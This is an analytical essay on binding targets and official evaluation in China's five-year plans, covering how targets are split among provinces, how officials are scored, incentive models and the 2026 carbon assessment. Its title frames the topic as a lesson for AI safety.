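# Binding Targets and the Evaluation of Officials in China's Five-Year Plans, and What They Suggest for AI Safety

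## How plans and officials' careers are connected

A five-year plan sets out the Chinese government's economic and social goals for the next five years and its main policies for reaching them. China adopted its first in 1953, on the Soviet model, and its fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030. Since 2006 each plan has included a short list of binding targets, such as a percentage cut in energy used per unit of GDP, for which governments rather than companies are accountable. The central government divides most of these targets among the provinces, which divide them among cities and counties, and the Communist Party considers the results when it assesses officials. This link to careers has led local governments to act on problems they had long neglected, but some have also falsified figures or switched off the electricity to meet a target. The record is relevant to AI safety, the prevention of severe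 harm from advanced AI systems, because the risk of such harm builds slowly and any single official has little reason to tackle it.

### From commands to guidance

Drafting of a five-year plan starts inside the Party. Heilmann and Melton (2013), in *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012*, describe a cycle that begins as much as two years before the plan itself. In the autumn before the plan period, the Party's Central Committee, a body of about two hundred senior members, approves a fairly short set of recommendations. The State Council, China's cabinet, then expands them into an outline, written mostly by its planning ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC). The National People's Congress, the legislature, approves the outline the following March. Ministries, provinces and cities then write thousands of more detailed plans under it, some of which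 take a year or two to appear.

Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, traces work on the current plan to a Party meeting in July 2024. A consultation between January and October 2025 reportedly drew more than a million comments, which the drafters condensed into about 1,500 suggestions. Harris doubts that the consultation ranged very widely, since the resulting plan contains few if any radical proposals.

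On 12 March 2026 the legislature approved the plan and passed a law that puts this routine into statute (Xinhua, *China adopts law on national development planning*, 2026). Wei's *Law on National Development Plans* (2026) compares the final text with earlier drafts. Under the law, changing an approved plan requires the Party centre's consent and a vote of the legislature's standing committee. The government must split the plan's main indicators into yearly targets and evaluate progress at mid-term and again before the period ends. The results are an "important reference" for judging how regions and departments have performed their duties. The law does not use the term "binding target", so the distinction between binding and other targets still depends on the plans themselves and on the Party's personnel practice.

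China's five-year plans used to be called *jihua*, a word that suggests a Soviet-style order to produce a set amount of steel. The CCP Central Committee's *CCP's 11th Five-Year Program Proposal (Chinese Text)* (2005) uses *jihua* for the plan then ending, but calls the one starting in 2006 a *guihua*, which suggests a broad strategy more than an instruction. Planning had mostly changed before the name did. Planners had been moving away from output quotas since 1993, and the premier, Zhu Rongji, dropped compulsory economic targets altogether at the end of the 1990s. Naughton, in *The New Common Economic Program*, found few quantitative targets and no specific industrial programmes in the 2005 proposals.

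However, the plan that took the softer name also introduced binding targets, and Heilmann and Melton noticed that phrases from the command era, such as the "level-by-level subdivision" of targets, reappeared in NDRC documents. Companies kept the discretion that guidance gave them, while local governments lost some of theirs on a few chosen indicators.

A **binding target** (*yueshuxing zhibiao*) is a plan indicator that governments are responsible for meeting; Chinese planners describe it as a government promise. An **anticipatory target** (*yuqixing zhibiao*) is a result that the government expects and leaves mainly to markets. Some English translations call binding targets "obligatory" or "mandatory" and anticipatory targets "expected" or "indicative". China Securities Journal's *十一五”时期经济社会发展的主要指标* (2006), which reprints the plan's table of main indicators, has 22 entries for 2006–2010,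 eight of them binding. The anticipatory targets included GDP growth of 7.5 per cent a year and 45 million new urban jobs. The binding targets included a 20 per cent cut in energy intensity (energy used per unit of GDP), a 10 per cent cut in the main pollutants, a minimum area of farmland, and a rise in rural medical insurance coverage from 23.5 to more than 80 per cent. The current plan has 20 indicators, eight of them binding.

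### Who appoints officials, and for how long

A binding target has force because it comes from the people who decide an official's next job. Below the centre, China has provincial, city, county and township governments, with a Party committee at each level. The Party manages the appointment and promotion of officials known as **cadres**. Its Organization Department, which has a branch at every level down to the county, keeps files on them, assesses them and proposes names for posts. Since a reform in 1984, each Party committee has generally managed the leading posts one level below it, instead of two levels as before. The centre therefore chooses provincial governors and Party secretaries, provinces choose city leaders, including the mayors to whom they assign targets, and cities choose most county leaders. Some posts are still managed from two levels up, and provincial committees have a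 say over who becomes a county's Party secretary.

A local leader's formal term is five years, the same length as a plan, but leaders usually move sooner. Research on city Party secretaries and mayors commonly finds that they stay around three to four years. The Party rotates them partly to keep them from becoming entrenched locally and partly to spread loyalty to central policy. Sarah Eaton and Genia Kostka, who did fieldwork in Shanxi, Hunan and Shandong between 2010 and 2012, argued in *Authoritarian Environmentalism Undermined?* (2014) that rotation led leaders who expected to leave soon to prefer quick, visible measures over slow restructuring whose benefits would arrive under a successor. An official who stays three and a half years cannot see a five-year plan through from beginning to end. Most places therefore change leaders at least once during each plan, and many leaders finish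 one plan and start the next without being responsible for the whole of either.

The **responsibility letter** (*mubiao zerenshu*) ties targets to officials' careers. A named leader signs it with the level above, and it lists the targets for the period, often with points attached to each, along with the rewards and penalties. The leader then draws up similar letters with subordinates. This practice, the target responsibility system, is much older than binding targets. Kostka and Goron (2020), in *Allocation of Environmental Targets in China*, date it to the 1980s, when superiors began evaluating officials each year on goals such as GDP growth. They contrast it with environmental targets in Western countries, which usually bind a government in law and do not affect anyone's promotion. In China, the sanctions fall on individuals and are imposed administratively, out of public view. They range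 from lost bonuses and poorer prospects to removal from office.

A **one-vote veto** (*yipiao foujue*) is the harshest clause such a letter can contain. Failing the veto item cancels good results on everything else, so an official with excellent growth figures can still lose the year's honours and any chance of promotion. Local governments used vetoes for birth control and public order well before 2006. According to Heilmann and Melton, officials historically took the "hard" targets of population control, social stability and economic growth seriously but could safely ignore most others. From 2004 the central government also gave provinces ceilings on accidental deaths.

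Until the early 1990s, targets in the five-year plans were only loosely linked to the assessment of cadres. The environmental targets of the 2001–2005 plan were so vaguely defined that superiors could hardly enforce them. In response, the NDRC's drafters wrote the binding targets of 2006 as clear numbers that both planners and organization departments could check. Performance contracts then made some of them veto targets. According to Kostka and Goron, most binding environmental targets since 2006 have had that status.

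### What a superior cannot see

All of this assumes that the number in the letter fairly represents what the superior wants, but often it covers only part of that. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled an employee with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. In their model, an employee rewarded for a measured duty works harder at it and puts less effort into the others, because time and attention spent on one duty make the next more of a strain.

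Suppose a county leader divides working days between saving energy, which the city measures every year, and maintaining dams, which nobody checks until one fails. Let *d* days on either task be worth 10√*d* to the public, so that the first days do the most good. Left alone, the leader works 72 days and splits them evenly. Each task yields 10√36 = 60, for a total of 120. The city then makes energy a veto item, and the leader works 100 days, all on energy. The energy result rises from 60 to 100, but the dams get nothing, so the total falls from 120 to 100. The policy looks successful to the city because it sees the energy result but not the neglected dams.

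The conclusion can reverse if the starting point is different. If the leader had been working less before, giving each task only 16 days, the total would have been 40 + 40 = 80, and the same veto would have raised it to 100. A strong target does the least damage where officials were already doing little unmeasured work.

Holmström and Milgrom give the best strength of reward, β, for the measured task when the superior cannot observe the other one at all:

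$$\beta=\frac{B_1-B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1+r\sigma^2\left(C_{11}-\dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}$$

Here *B*₁ is the value to the superior of a little more effort on the measured task, and *B*₂ is the same for the hidden task. The *C* terms describe how quickly the work becomes burdensome to the official, and *C*₁₂ shows how much effort on one task adds to the burden of the other. *r* is the official's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of noise in the measurement. When the tasks compete for attention, *C*₁₂ is positive and the value of the hidden task is subtracted in the numerator. The more the dams matter, the weaker the reward for energy should be, and it can fall to zero. If the tasks help each other, *C*₁₂ is negative and the reward should be stronger. In both cases, more noise calls for a weaker reward. The model assumes that pay rises smoothly with results, which is not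 how a veto works, so it can indicate whether a reward should be stronger or weaker but not how large it should be in a Chinese county.

The binding targets of 2006 can be seen partly as a fix for this problem. Superiors already saw and rewarded growth, but pollution and wasted energy, like the dams in the example, were hard for them to see until the targets became binding. The change could not do the same for whatever was still unmeasured, and each new veto item gives officials another reason to neglect it.

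Two older observations concern the measurement itself. Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England, remarked in 1975, with the money supply in mind, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. Energy use per unit of GDP may follow efficiency closely until officials' careers depend on it, and less closely afterwards, because a county can improve the ratio by reporting more GDP. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, argued in the same decade that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell's problem includes the temptation to falsify figures, while Holmström and Milgrom's arises even when every figure is honest.

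### Why a target might lengthen the horizon

Despite these drawbacks, binding targets may have a benefit that matters more when a danger develops slowly. An official's time horizon is how far ahead they consider consequences when making decisions, and a three-year posting keeps it short. A binding target might lengthen it in two ways.

Five-year plans tie officials to goals set by their predecessors. Heilmann and Melton point out that national leaders change out of step with the plans, since new governments took office in 2003 and 2008 while new plans began in 2001 and 2006. Incoming leaders therefore spend about three years under a plan that their predecessors wrote, which Heilmann and Melton call "plan lock-in". Because assessments use plan targets, the careers of lower-level officials also come to depend on goals that somebody else set. An official who starts a slow project has some reason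 to expect that the next official will need it too. Chinese leaders also credit the plans with continuity. Li (2026), in *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*, the speech that presented the planning law to the legislature, listed continuity among the advantages of five-year plans and urged successive terms of leaders to follow a single blueprint, but he was promoting the law. Heilmann and Melton's argument is better grounded because it draws on documents and interviews with planners, but it too describes how the incentives are arranged and does not measure whether local officials looked further ahead.

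A binding target also makes the later years harder for a city that delays. A 20 per cent cut in energy intensity over five years requires about 4.4 per cent a year. If a city does nothing for two years, the remaining three require about 7.2 per cent each. If officials were evaluated only at the end, a mayor about to leave office could leave those larger cuts to a successor, so the yearly check matters as much as the five-year total. Chongqing, for instance, gave its counties six binding targets from 2006 and repeated them in every annual plan, with an evaluation each year.

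The idea that the targets lengthened officials' horizons is a testable hypothesis. If it is right, officials should spread their effort fairly evenly over the five years, the effort should continue when the mayor changes midway, and officials should sometimes choose measures that bring results only after the plan ends. If the targets only moved the horizon to the plan's last December, effort should bunch just before the deadline, as it did in 2010 when some local governments cut power to meet their energy targets, and the gains should fade once the next plan drops the indicator or counts it differently.

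## Choosing what to bind, how strictly, and who carries it

Planners have rewritten the list of binding targets for every plan since 2006, and their choices partly determine whether a target outlasts the officials who sign for it.

### What makes an indicator eligible

A superior can divide a target among provinces and check their shares only if the target is measurable. Governments also need enough control over the result to be held responsible for it, and the leadership must want it enough to let officials' careers depend on it. These conditions are an interpretation of planners' choices, not an official test. Huanqiu's *读懂“十五五”主要指标的深意* (2026), a commentary on a state-run news site, offers looser conditions: the main indicators should be quantifiable and representative, and a longer list is not better.

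Planners seldom make a target binding if they doubt they can meet it. Economic growth is easy to measure and matters a great deal to leaders, but it depends on export markets and household spending, and its target has been anticipatory rather than binding in every plan since 2006. The current plan gives no number, saying only that growth should stay "within a reasonable range" and that the government will propose a figure each year. In People's Daily's *20项主要指标，描绘未来五年中国发展新图景* (2026), Zheng Bei, a deputy head of the NDRC, says this leaves room for restructuring and reform. The Tokyo economist 齋藤 (2026), in *中国：第15次5カ年計画を読み解く*, argues instead that a shrinking and ageing population has made a fairly high five-year growth goal too risky to announce.

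Research spending is anticipatory for a similar reason, since companies pay for most of it. Forest cover, which local governments can increase by planting trees, is binding. The pattern has exceptions. Governments run the hospitals that treat most patients, yet the number of doctors and nurses per thousand people is only anticipatory. Average schooling among working-age people is binding, although it rises by less than a tenth of a year annually, and part of the rise comes from older people with little schooling leaving the age group.

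The adopted plan calls for dividing responsibility for the binding indicators among regions and departments, but for the anticipatory ones it calls only for favourable policies, institutions and laws.

The table gives the main indicators in each plan since 2006 and the ones that planners bound.

| Plan | Main indicators | Binding | What the binding indicators cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 22 | 8 | Energy intensity, industrial water use, main pollutants, forest cover, farmland, total population, urban pensions, rural medical insurance |
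| 2011–2015 | 24 | 12 | Energy intensity, carbon intensity, non-fossil energy, industrial water use, main pollutants, forests, farmland, total population, compulsory schooling, urban pensions, medical insurance, subsidised housing |
| 2016–2020 | 25 | 13 | Energy intensity, carbon intensity, non-fossil energy, water use, main pollutants, air quality, surface water quality, forests, farmland, new building land, years of schooling, rural poverty, rebuilding of run-down housing |
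| 2021–2025 | 20 | 8 | Energy intensity, carbon intensity, air quality, surface water quality, forest cover, years of schooling, grain capacity, energy capacity |
| 2026–2030 | 20 | 8 | Carbon intensity, non-fossil energy, fine-particle pollution, water quality, forest cover, years of schooling, grain capacity, energy capacity |

Authors report different totals because a single entry, such as main pollutants, can hold several figures. Kostka and Goron count only environmental targets and find five, nine and twelve in the first three plans.

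The list of binding targets grew until 2020 and then shrank sharply. Pensions, insurance and housing were dropped, and the 2021 plan added a security category in which every indicator is binding.

### The list for 2026–2030

The 20 indicators below come from the draft that the Chinese government (2026) put before the legislature on 5 March 2026. People's Daily reports the same split between binding and anticipatory indicators in the adopted plan.

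| Indicator | 2025 | 2030 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in carbon intensity over five years | 17.7% | 17% | Binding |
| Non-fossil share of energy use | 21.7% | 25% | Binding |
| Fine particles (PM2.5) in city air, micrograms per cubic metre | 28 | under 27 | Binding |
| Share of water bodies of good quality | 80% | 85% | Binding |
| Forest cover | 25.1% (2024) | 25.8% | Binding |
| Average schooling, working-age population | 11.3 years | 11.7 years | Binding |
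| Grain production capacity | 695m tonnes | about 725m tonnes | Binding |
| Energy production capacity, coal equivalent | 5.13bn tonnes | 5.8bn tonnes | Binding |
| GDP growth | 5% | reasonable range, set yearly | Anticipatory |
| Growth in output per worker | 6.1% | faster than GDP | Anticipatory |
| Urban share of residents | 67.9% | 71% | Anticipatory |
| Growth in research spending | 9.1% | over 7% a year | Anticipatory |
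| High-value patents per 10,000 people | 16 | over 22 | Anticipatory |
| Core digital industries, share of GDP | 10.5% (2024) | 12.5% | Anticipatory |
| Urban unemployment | 5.2% | under 5.5% | Anticipatory |
| Growth in income per person | 5% | in step with GDP | Anticipatory |
| Doctors and nurses per 1,000 people | 3.1 and 4.3 | 3.7 and 5.1 | Anticipatory |
| Care-home beds equipped for nursing | 68% | 73% | Anticipatory |
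| Childcare enrolment under age three | – | up 6 points | Anticipatory |
| Life expectancy | 79.25 years | 80 years | Anticipatory |

None of the economic or innovation indicators is binding, including the one for digital industries, which comes closest to covering AI. Five of the eight binding indicators are environmental. 廖's *绿色低碳，5项指标展现中国行动* quotes Tian Zhiyu, an energy researcher, who expects carbon and power markets to help meet these targets because companies will have to pay to pollute.

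A binding target can be easy to meet. City air has to improve by little more than one microgram in five years. Carbon intensity (carbon dioxide emitted per unit of GDP) has to fall by 17 per cent, but if the economy grows by more than about 3.8 per cent a year, total emissions can rise even if every province meets its share. Patel (2026), in *Q&A*, an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief, compares this target with China's pledge to cut carbon intensity by more than 65 per cent between 2005 and 2030. Under the calculation method in use when China made that pledge, the new plan would have needed a cut of 23 per cent. The planners have since changed the method and lowered the goal.

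The energy capacity target differs in kind from the others because nobody has to restrain anything to meet it. It requires China to be able to produce 13 per cent more energy in 2030 than in 2025, or about 2.5 per cent more each year, from coal and oil as well as from wind and sunlight. The plan defines grain capacity as the output that farmers can reliably reach, and energy capacity is similarly what the country could supply, whether or not it needs that much in an ordinary year. Spare capacity is expensive to keep and pays off mainly in a crisis, so companies tend to provide too little of it, as they do with clean air. But a coal province would probably welcome an order to expand its mines, even though it must also meet a carbon target.

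齋藤 takes the large increases in both capacities as a sign that security has become more important relative to the economy under Xi Jinping. The choice also shows that binding targets can serve different goals. They were associated with the environment when they were introduced in 2006 because of the leaders' priorities at the time, and a later leadership has used them to increase fuel production. Anyone who wants to use them for another purpose can expect the list of targets to reflect what leaders worry about, even if outside experts think other dangers are greater.

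### How energy intensity lost its place

Energy intensity was a binding target in four consecutive plans, most recently with a goal of cutting it by 13.5 per cent in 2021–2025. In the new plan it swaps places with the non-fossil share of energy, which becomes binding again. That share was binding from 2011 to 2020, and the 2021 plan then moved it into the body of the text. Xinhua, however, presented the change as a sharper focus on low-carbon energy.

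The adopted 15th Five-Year Plan includes a cut of "about 10 per cent" in energy intensity, but the target appears in a chapter on saving energy in key sectors and not among the 20 main indicators, so it is not binding. The International Energy Agency's policy summary, *15th Five Year Plan* (2026), misleadingly lists it as a "headline goal" beside the 17 per cent cut for carbon. The energy target works out at 2.1 per cent a year, less than half the pace of the 2006 plan.

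The change made sense because energy intensity treats all energy alike, so a new aluminium smelter damages a province's ratio as much when it runs on wind power as when it runs on coal. Patel quotes Ma Jun, who directs a Chinese environmental institute, as saying that controlling carbon instead gives renewable energy more room to expand while placing tighter limits on fossil fuels. The government calls the new arrangement dual control of carbon, meaning limits on both total emissions and emissions per unit of GDP, although the plan contains no figure for the total. The disadvantage is that a province can now raise its non-fossil share by building solar farms without wasting less energy.

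Energy saving may still have some force, because the adopted plan asks governments to divide responsibility for environmental tasks as well as for binding indicators. The NDRC could therefore still assign provinces a share of the 10 per cent, but provincial leaders would know that energy saving is no longer on the short list of binding indicators.

### Dividing the 20 per cent

The bargaining over energy intensity in 2006 is the best-documented example of how a national figure becomes a set of local ones. The Central Committee's recommendations of October 2005 called for a cut of about 20 per cent by 2010. Energy use had grown faster than the economy in 2003 and 2004, after two decades of usually growing more slowly, and leaders wanted to reverse that. The recommendations contain no calculation behind the number. Leaders set it without adding up what each province could save, which helps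 explain the arguments that followed.

The yearly pace *x* comes to about 4.4 per cent, not 4, because each cut applies to a figure that earlier cuts have already reduced:

$$(1-x)^5=0.8\quad\text{so}\quad x=1-0.8^{1/5}\approx 0.044$$

Five successive cuts of 4 per cent would total only 18.5 per cent. The target also does little to limit total energy use. With the 7.5 per cent growth the plan expected, energy use could have risen by 15 per cent over the five years. At 11 per cent, close to China's actual growth, it could have risen by 35 per cent.

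The NDRC asked provinces for proposals. According to Kostka and Goron, 15 of them offered exactly the national figure of 20 per cent, 12 offered less and 4 offered more. The NDRC pressed the 12 to come closer to 20 per cent, and all but Tibet raised their offers. When the State Council confirmed the targets in September 2006, nearly nine months into the plan, they ranged from 12 per cent in Hainan and Tibet to 30 per cent in Jilin, or from 2.5 to 6.9 per cent a year.

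Some of the provinces that had promised the largest cuts soon regretted it. Jilin and Shanxi, which had promised 30 and 25 per cent, asked for relief, and they and Inner Mongolia ended up with targets of 22 per cent. Xinjiang achieved 8.9 per cent against a target of 20, and the central government left it out of the final evaluation. This was lenient for a supposed veto target, and other provinces learned to argue for low targets. Before the 2011 plan, Guangdong wrote publicly to the central government that its energy intensity was already only 60 per cent of the national average. Ningxia, a poor region with heavy industry, asked for a target of 2.1 per cent and got 15. Inner Mongolia also got 15, which experts thought generous given how fast its coal mining and energy use were growing.

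Feng and Yuan, two Chinese researchers whom Kostka and Goron quote, describe the bargaining that resulted. Provinces open with a low offer, and the centre expects this and opens high, so a province that states honestly what it can do loses out.

### Neither fair nor efficient

Kostka and Goron concluded that the allocation was neither fair nor efficient. Fairness and efficiency can conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two provinces must save eight units of energy between them. Saving *q* units costs *q*² in province A, which has old factories, and 3*q*² in province B, which has modern ones. If each saves four, the total cost is 16 + 48 = 64. The cheapest split makes the last unit cost the same in both provinces, so A saves six and B saves two, for a total of 36 + 12 = 48. That is a quarter cheaper, but A's own cost more than doubles. Provinces with old factories are often poor,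 so the efficient split is fair only if B compensates A.

Provincial governments made both halves of this argument in 2011. Eastern provinces pointed out that they were already fairly efficient and that saving energy would cost less inland. Central and western provinces replied that the east had grown rich on their cheap energy and labour and should now go first. Shandong complained that it was left with the energy bill for making fertiliser that grew other provinces' crops.

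The centre settled on a compromise that satisfied neither side. It sorted the provinces into five groups for 2011–2015 without explaining how, and 22 of the 31 ended up within one percentage point of the national target. Richer provinces tended to receive slightly higher targets, so fairness had some influence. But researchers who modelled the cost and potential of savings found that Qinghai, Hainan and Xinjiang had much lower carbon targets than they could have met.

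The pattern repeats inside provinces. Between 2016 and 2020 Shandong gave Qingdao, a rich port, an energy target of 16 per cent and gave 17 per cent to rural Heze, where income per person was a fifth as high. In the Shandong city of Weifang, leaders from industrial Shouguang argued in 2012 that their workload was unrealistic, while those from rural Fangzi answered that they had hardly any industry in which to make savings. The city gave both nearly the same target. One county in Hunan told everyone to save 3.43 per cent every year, which compounds to 16 per cent over five years. A neighbouring county started at 5 per cent and later lowered the figure to 3.5, because its officials expected the easy savings to run out.

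Planners did not do better partly because they lacked reliable information. A director at a city economic bureau admitted that he could not check the energy figures companies gave him, and an official responsible for a whole city's water use had no time to visit any of the users. Without good data, equal shares are the easy choice. Politics explains much of the rest, since any departure from equal shares gives somebody a reason to lobby.

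The evidence that the process was opaque is strong, because it includes published targets from many provinces and 58 interviews that Kostka and Goron conducted in 2012. The interviews come from just three cities, so they are more useful for showing how the bargaining worked than how common it was. Whether the process was unfair depends more on how fairness is defined. The models that planners ignored give different weights to income, past emissions and future potential, and no calculation can settle which should count most. Nearly uniform targets also let anyone see whether a well-connected province received an easier target, which the models' targets would not.

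### How a target grows on the way down

Officials often raise a target before passing it on, so if one county fails, the others' surplus covers the gap and the city still meets its own target. In Chenzhou, a city in Hunan, the 2011–2015 target was an 8 per cent cut in emissions of sulphur dioxide, a gas that causes acid rain. The city gave two of its districts targets of 8.7 and 10 per cent. For the next plan, the city's own target was 13 per cent, and the same districts' targets were 30 and 25 per cent.

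Adding a point or two to a target is sensible insurance. A target more than twice as high as the city's own is harder to defend, and it falls on the level of government with the fewest staff and the least money. Energy intensity targets seem to have been raised less than sulphur dioxide targets as they were passed down. Jinan, the capital of Shandong, gave all ten of its counties and districts its own 17 per cent target in 2011. So the size of the increase depends on the target and the place.

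Growth targets also rise as they pass down the levels of government. The national growth goal for 2016–2020 was 6.5 per cent a year, but Hunan aimed for 8.5 per cent, Chenzhou for 9 and one of Chenzhou's counties for 10.5. An official there faced inflated targets for both pollution and growth, and a new factory might help meet the growth target only by making the pollution target much harder to meet.

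Fast local growth can also make the country miss an energy-intensity target that every province has met. For example, two provinces might each have a GDP of 100, with one using 200 units of energy and the other 100, which is 1.5 units per unit of GDP overall. Both cut their intensity by 20 per cent, but the heavy user doubles its GDP while the other grows by half. Together they now use 440 units to produce 350, or 1.26 per unit. Their combined intensity has fallen by only 16 per cent, because the heavy user now produces a larger share of GDP. Kostka and Goron cite a calculation with a similar result for 2011–2015. If all provinces had hit their own growth targets, national energy intensity would have fallen by 14.9 per cent instead of the intended 16.

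Local officials can protect themselves from rising targets by hiding how much they can do. Their superiors tend to set higher targets for whoever did well last time, a practice known as "whipping the fast ox" and an example of what economists call the **ratchet effect**. In 2012, some local governments in Hunan told Kostka and Goron that they had kept their energy and emission targets below what they could manage, to leave easy savings for the plan starting in 2016.

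## Scoring officials on the target, and whether it affects promotion

By the end of 2006 every province had a share of the energy target, but there were no detailed rules for scoring the results. China missed its energy and pollution goals that year, as the State Council conceded in its 2007 work plan. In early 2007, output in the six heavy industries that accounted for nearly 70 per cent of industrial energy use was growing by more than 20 per cent a year. The State Council listed unclear responsibility among the causes, and that November it issued rules for scoring the provinces every year.

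### The 2007 rules

A province could earn 100 points, 40 for the cut in energy intensity and 60 for measures that were supposed to bring cuts about.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Cut in energy intensity, against the year's target | 40 |
| Shifting the local economy away from heavy industry | 20 |
| Investing in energy saving and completing key projects | 10 |
| Developing and spreading energy-saving technology | 9 |
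| Managing energy use in large companies | 8 |
| Groundwork such as metering and statistics | 5 |
| Dividing the target among lower governments | 3 |
| Enforcing energy laws | 3 |
| Leadership and organisation | 2 |

Meeting the year's energy intensity target earned all 40 points for the result. A province that got 90 per cent of the way earned 36, and one that got halfway earned 20. Going past the target earned up to nine extra points. A province with a total of 95 or more was graded "exceeded", one with at least 80 "met", and one with at least 60 "basically met". Below 60, it failed. But the target was also a veto item, so a province that missed it for the year failed whatever its total, even with partial marks.

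Beijing Review (2008) reported that the yearly check covered 31 provincial-level governments and 1,000 large companies, and the results went to the Party's Organization Department. Leaders of a province that failed could not receive annual awards or honorary titles. The central government stopped approving new energy-intensive projects there, and the province had a month to send the State Council a corrective plan. Jin, Kuramochi and Asuka (2013), in *Energy and CO2 Intensity Reduction Policies in China*, add that the central government could cut its support for local infrastructure. They argue that such penalties damage leaders' careers by holding back growth. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

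The 60 points for measures could, in principle, encourage officials to plan beyond their own terms. If a mayor pays to replace an old heating network, most of the savings may come under the next mayor, but the current mayor gets the points for the investment this year. But measures are easier to stage than results. Under similar scoring rules for the 2011–2015 carbon intensity target, a province earned two points for a working committee of senior officials on climate change, one for holding events on National Low-Carbon Day and one for other distinctive publicity. For 34 of the 50 points that did not depend on the carbon target itself, assessors relied on official documents and site visits. This kind of scoring encourages officials to carry out required steps for the record, with little effect on the problem.

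Under the same carbon rules, a province that missed a veto item failed regardless of its total score. The carbon target was worth 50 points, half for the year's cut and half for progress since the start of the plan, and both halves were veto items. A province that reached 96 per cent of its yearly target and 98 per cent of its cumulative one, and earned every other point available, would score 24 + 24.5 + 50 = 98.5 and fail. A province that met both carbon targets exactly but earned only 10 of the other 50 points would score 60 and pass.

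### Few provinces failed

In the energy grades for 2011–2015, ten provinces received the top grade and 20 received the next. Xinjiang "basically met" its target, and none failed. By 2017 provinces also had limits on the growth of their total energy use. The government's table for that year, *2017 年度各省（区、市）“双控”考核结果* (2018), lists 12 provinces as exceeding their targets, 16 as meeting them and three as failing (Liaoning, Ningxia and Xinjiang).

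These grades depend heavily on the earlier bargaining over targets. Fujian exceeded its 2017 target of a 1 per cent cut in energy intensity, while Hebei, which had to cut by 4 per cent, received only the second grade. The grades alone therefore show little about which province's leader had done more. Both tables list Tibet as having "met" its targets, although its data were missing, according to the notes beneath them.

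### The carbon assessment of 2026

China has since replaced the points system with a simpler and harsher test. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top leadership body, approved the *Comprehensive Evaluation and Assessment Measures for Carbon Peaking and Carbon Neutrality* (2026) on 26 February, and the government published them on 23 April. In China Policy's *carbon control indicators to evaluate Party officials*, a digest of expert comment, Wu Hongjie of the China Carbon Neutrality 50 Forum says approval at that level is extremely rare in climate policy. The measures apply to provincial Party committees as well as governments, so a Party secretary cannot leave the work to the governor. The Organization Department oversees the assessment and the NDRC carries it out.

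Each year's assessment takes place in the following year, so the first results, for 2026, are due in 2027. It has five steps:

1. The province assesses itself and sends its report to the Party centre and the State Council.
2. The ministry in charge of each indicator rates the province as having met or missed it. For each miss, the ministry writes an opinion on the causes and suggests improvements.
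3. The NDRC checks some provinces on site or hires outside verifiers, who look at whether the data are genuine as well as at progress.
4. The NDRC proposes one of three grades, excellent, qualified or unqualified, and consults the Organization Department.
5. The Party centre and the State Council approve the result, which then goes to the province and to the Party's discipline inspectors.

According to pv magazine, a solar industry publication, provinces are rated on 14 indicators. The five control indicators are total carbon emissions, the cut in carbon intensity, total coal use, total oil use and the non-fossil share of energy. The nine supporting indicators cover energy saving, industry, construction, transport, public institutions and carbon trading, among other things. A province is rated excellent if it meets all 14, unqualified if it misses one control indicator or three supporting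 ones, and qualified otherwise.

A province graded unqualified has 30 working days to send the Party centre and the State Council a written plan with deadlines. If it does not fix the problems in time, the Organization Department and the NDRC may summon its leaders for a formal talk. Serious neglect of duty can lead to disciplinary action against individuals. A province that falsifies its data badly enough to distort the result is automatically graded unqualified. In natural disasters and other emergencies outside anyone's control, the NDRC may propose a different grade but must explain it to the centre.

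The grade then becomes an "important reference" in assessing, appointing and supervising provincial leaders. Xinhua's *China issues assessment measures for carbon peak, neutrality goals* (2026) translates the phrase as "key reference". This wording requires very little of the Organization Department. Under the Party's regulations on assessing leading officials, political standards come first, and assessors also consider ability, results and conduct. They use routine checks, yearly reviews, special assessments and an end-of-term review. The carbon grade is one part of this evidence, and outsiders cannot see how much weight it carries. Still, because the Organization Department helps run the carbon assessment, the result is harder for the people who choose leaders to overlook.

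pv magazine calls the new method stricter than earlier ones because it replaces points with pass or fail. That is only partly right, since provinces could already fail on a single veto item with almost full marks. The larger changes are that there are now five such items instead of one or two, and that nobody earns credit for committees and awareness days.

A province that must meet five control indicators is more likely to fail than its chance of missing any one of them suggests. If it had a 95 per cent chance of meeting each indicator, and the chances were independent, it would meet all five only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77), and about seven of the 31 provinces would fail each year. In reality fewer would fail, because the indicators move together. A province that burns less coal also emits less carbon, for example. But if the leadership wants failure to be rare, either provinces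 must be almost certain to meet each indicator or the targets must be easy. Provinces draft their own targets, and the NDRC reviews them before the centre approves them, which gives provinces another chance to argue for easy ones.

### Missing by 0.1 and missing by 10

The cases below use an invented province to show how the grades work. Its target is to get 25 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources in a given year, and it meets the other four control indicators in every case.

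| Non-fossil share (target 25%) | Supporting indicators missed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 25.0% | 0 | Excellent |
| 25.0% | 2 | Qualified |
| 24.9% | 0 | Unqualified |
| 15.0% | 0 | Unqualified |
| 35.0% | 3 | Unqualified |

The province gets the same grade whether it falls short by 0.1 of a point or by 10. At 35 per cent it is far ahead on what the leadership presumably cares about more, but it still fails because of three lesser indicators. A pass mark like this, where a tiny difference in the result changes the whole outcome, is a **cliff**. The NDRC will set yearly rules for judging each indicator, and it could allow a margin for small misses. A margin of half a point would let the province pass at 24.9 per cent, but it would only move the cliff to 24.5.

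A cliff also affects how hard officials try, and the effect is greatest for those who expect a close result. Suppose an official expects a result *m* against a target *T*, and luck, such as a cold winter or a factory closing, moves the outcome up or down with a standard deviation σ. If luck follows a normal distribution, the chance of meeting the target is

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-T}{\sigma}\right)$$

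where Φ is the share of a normal distribution lying below a given point. Let σ be half a percentage point, and let some extra work improve the expected result by 0.1 of a point. For an official who expects to land exactly on the target, the extra work raises the chance of passing from 50 to 58 per cent. For one who expects to finish a point short, it raises the chance only from 2.3 to 3.6 per cent, and for one who is a point ahead, from 97.7 to 98.6 per cent. The benefit to the climate is the same in all three cases, but only the official near the line has much reason to do the work.

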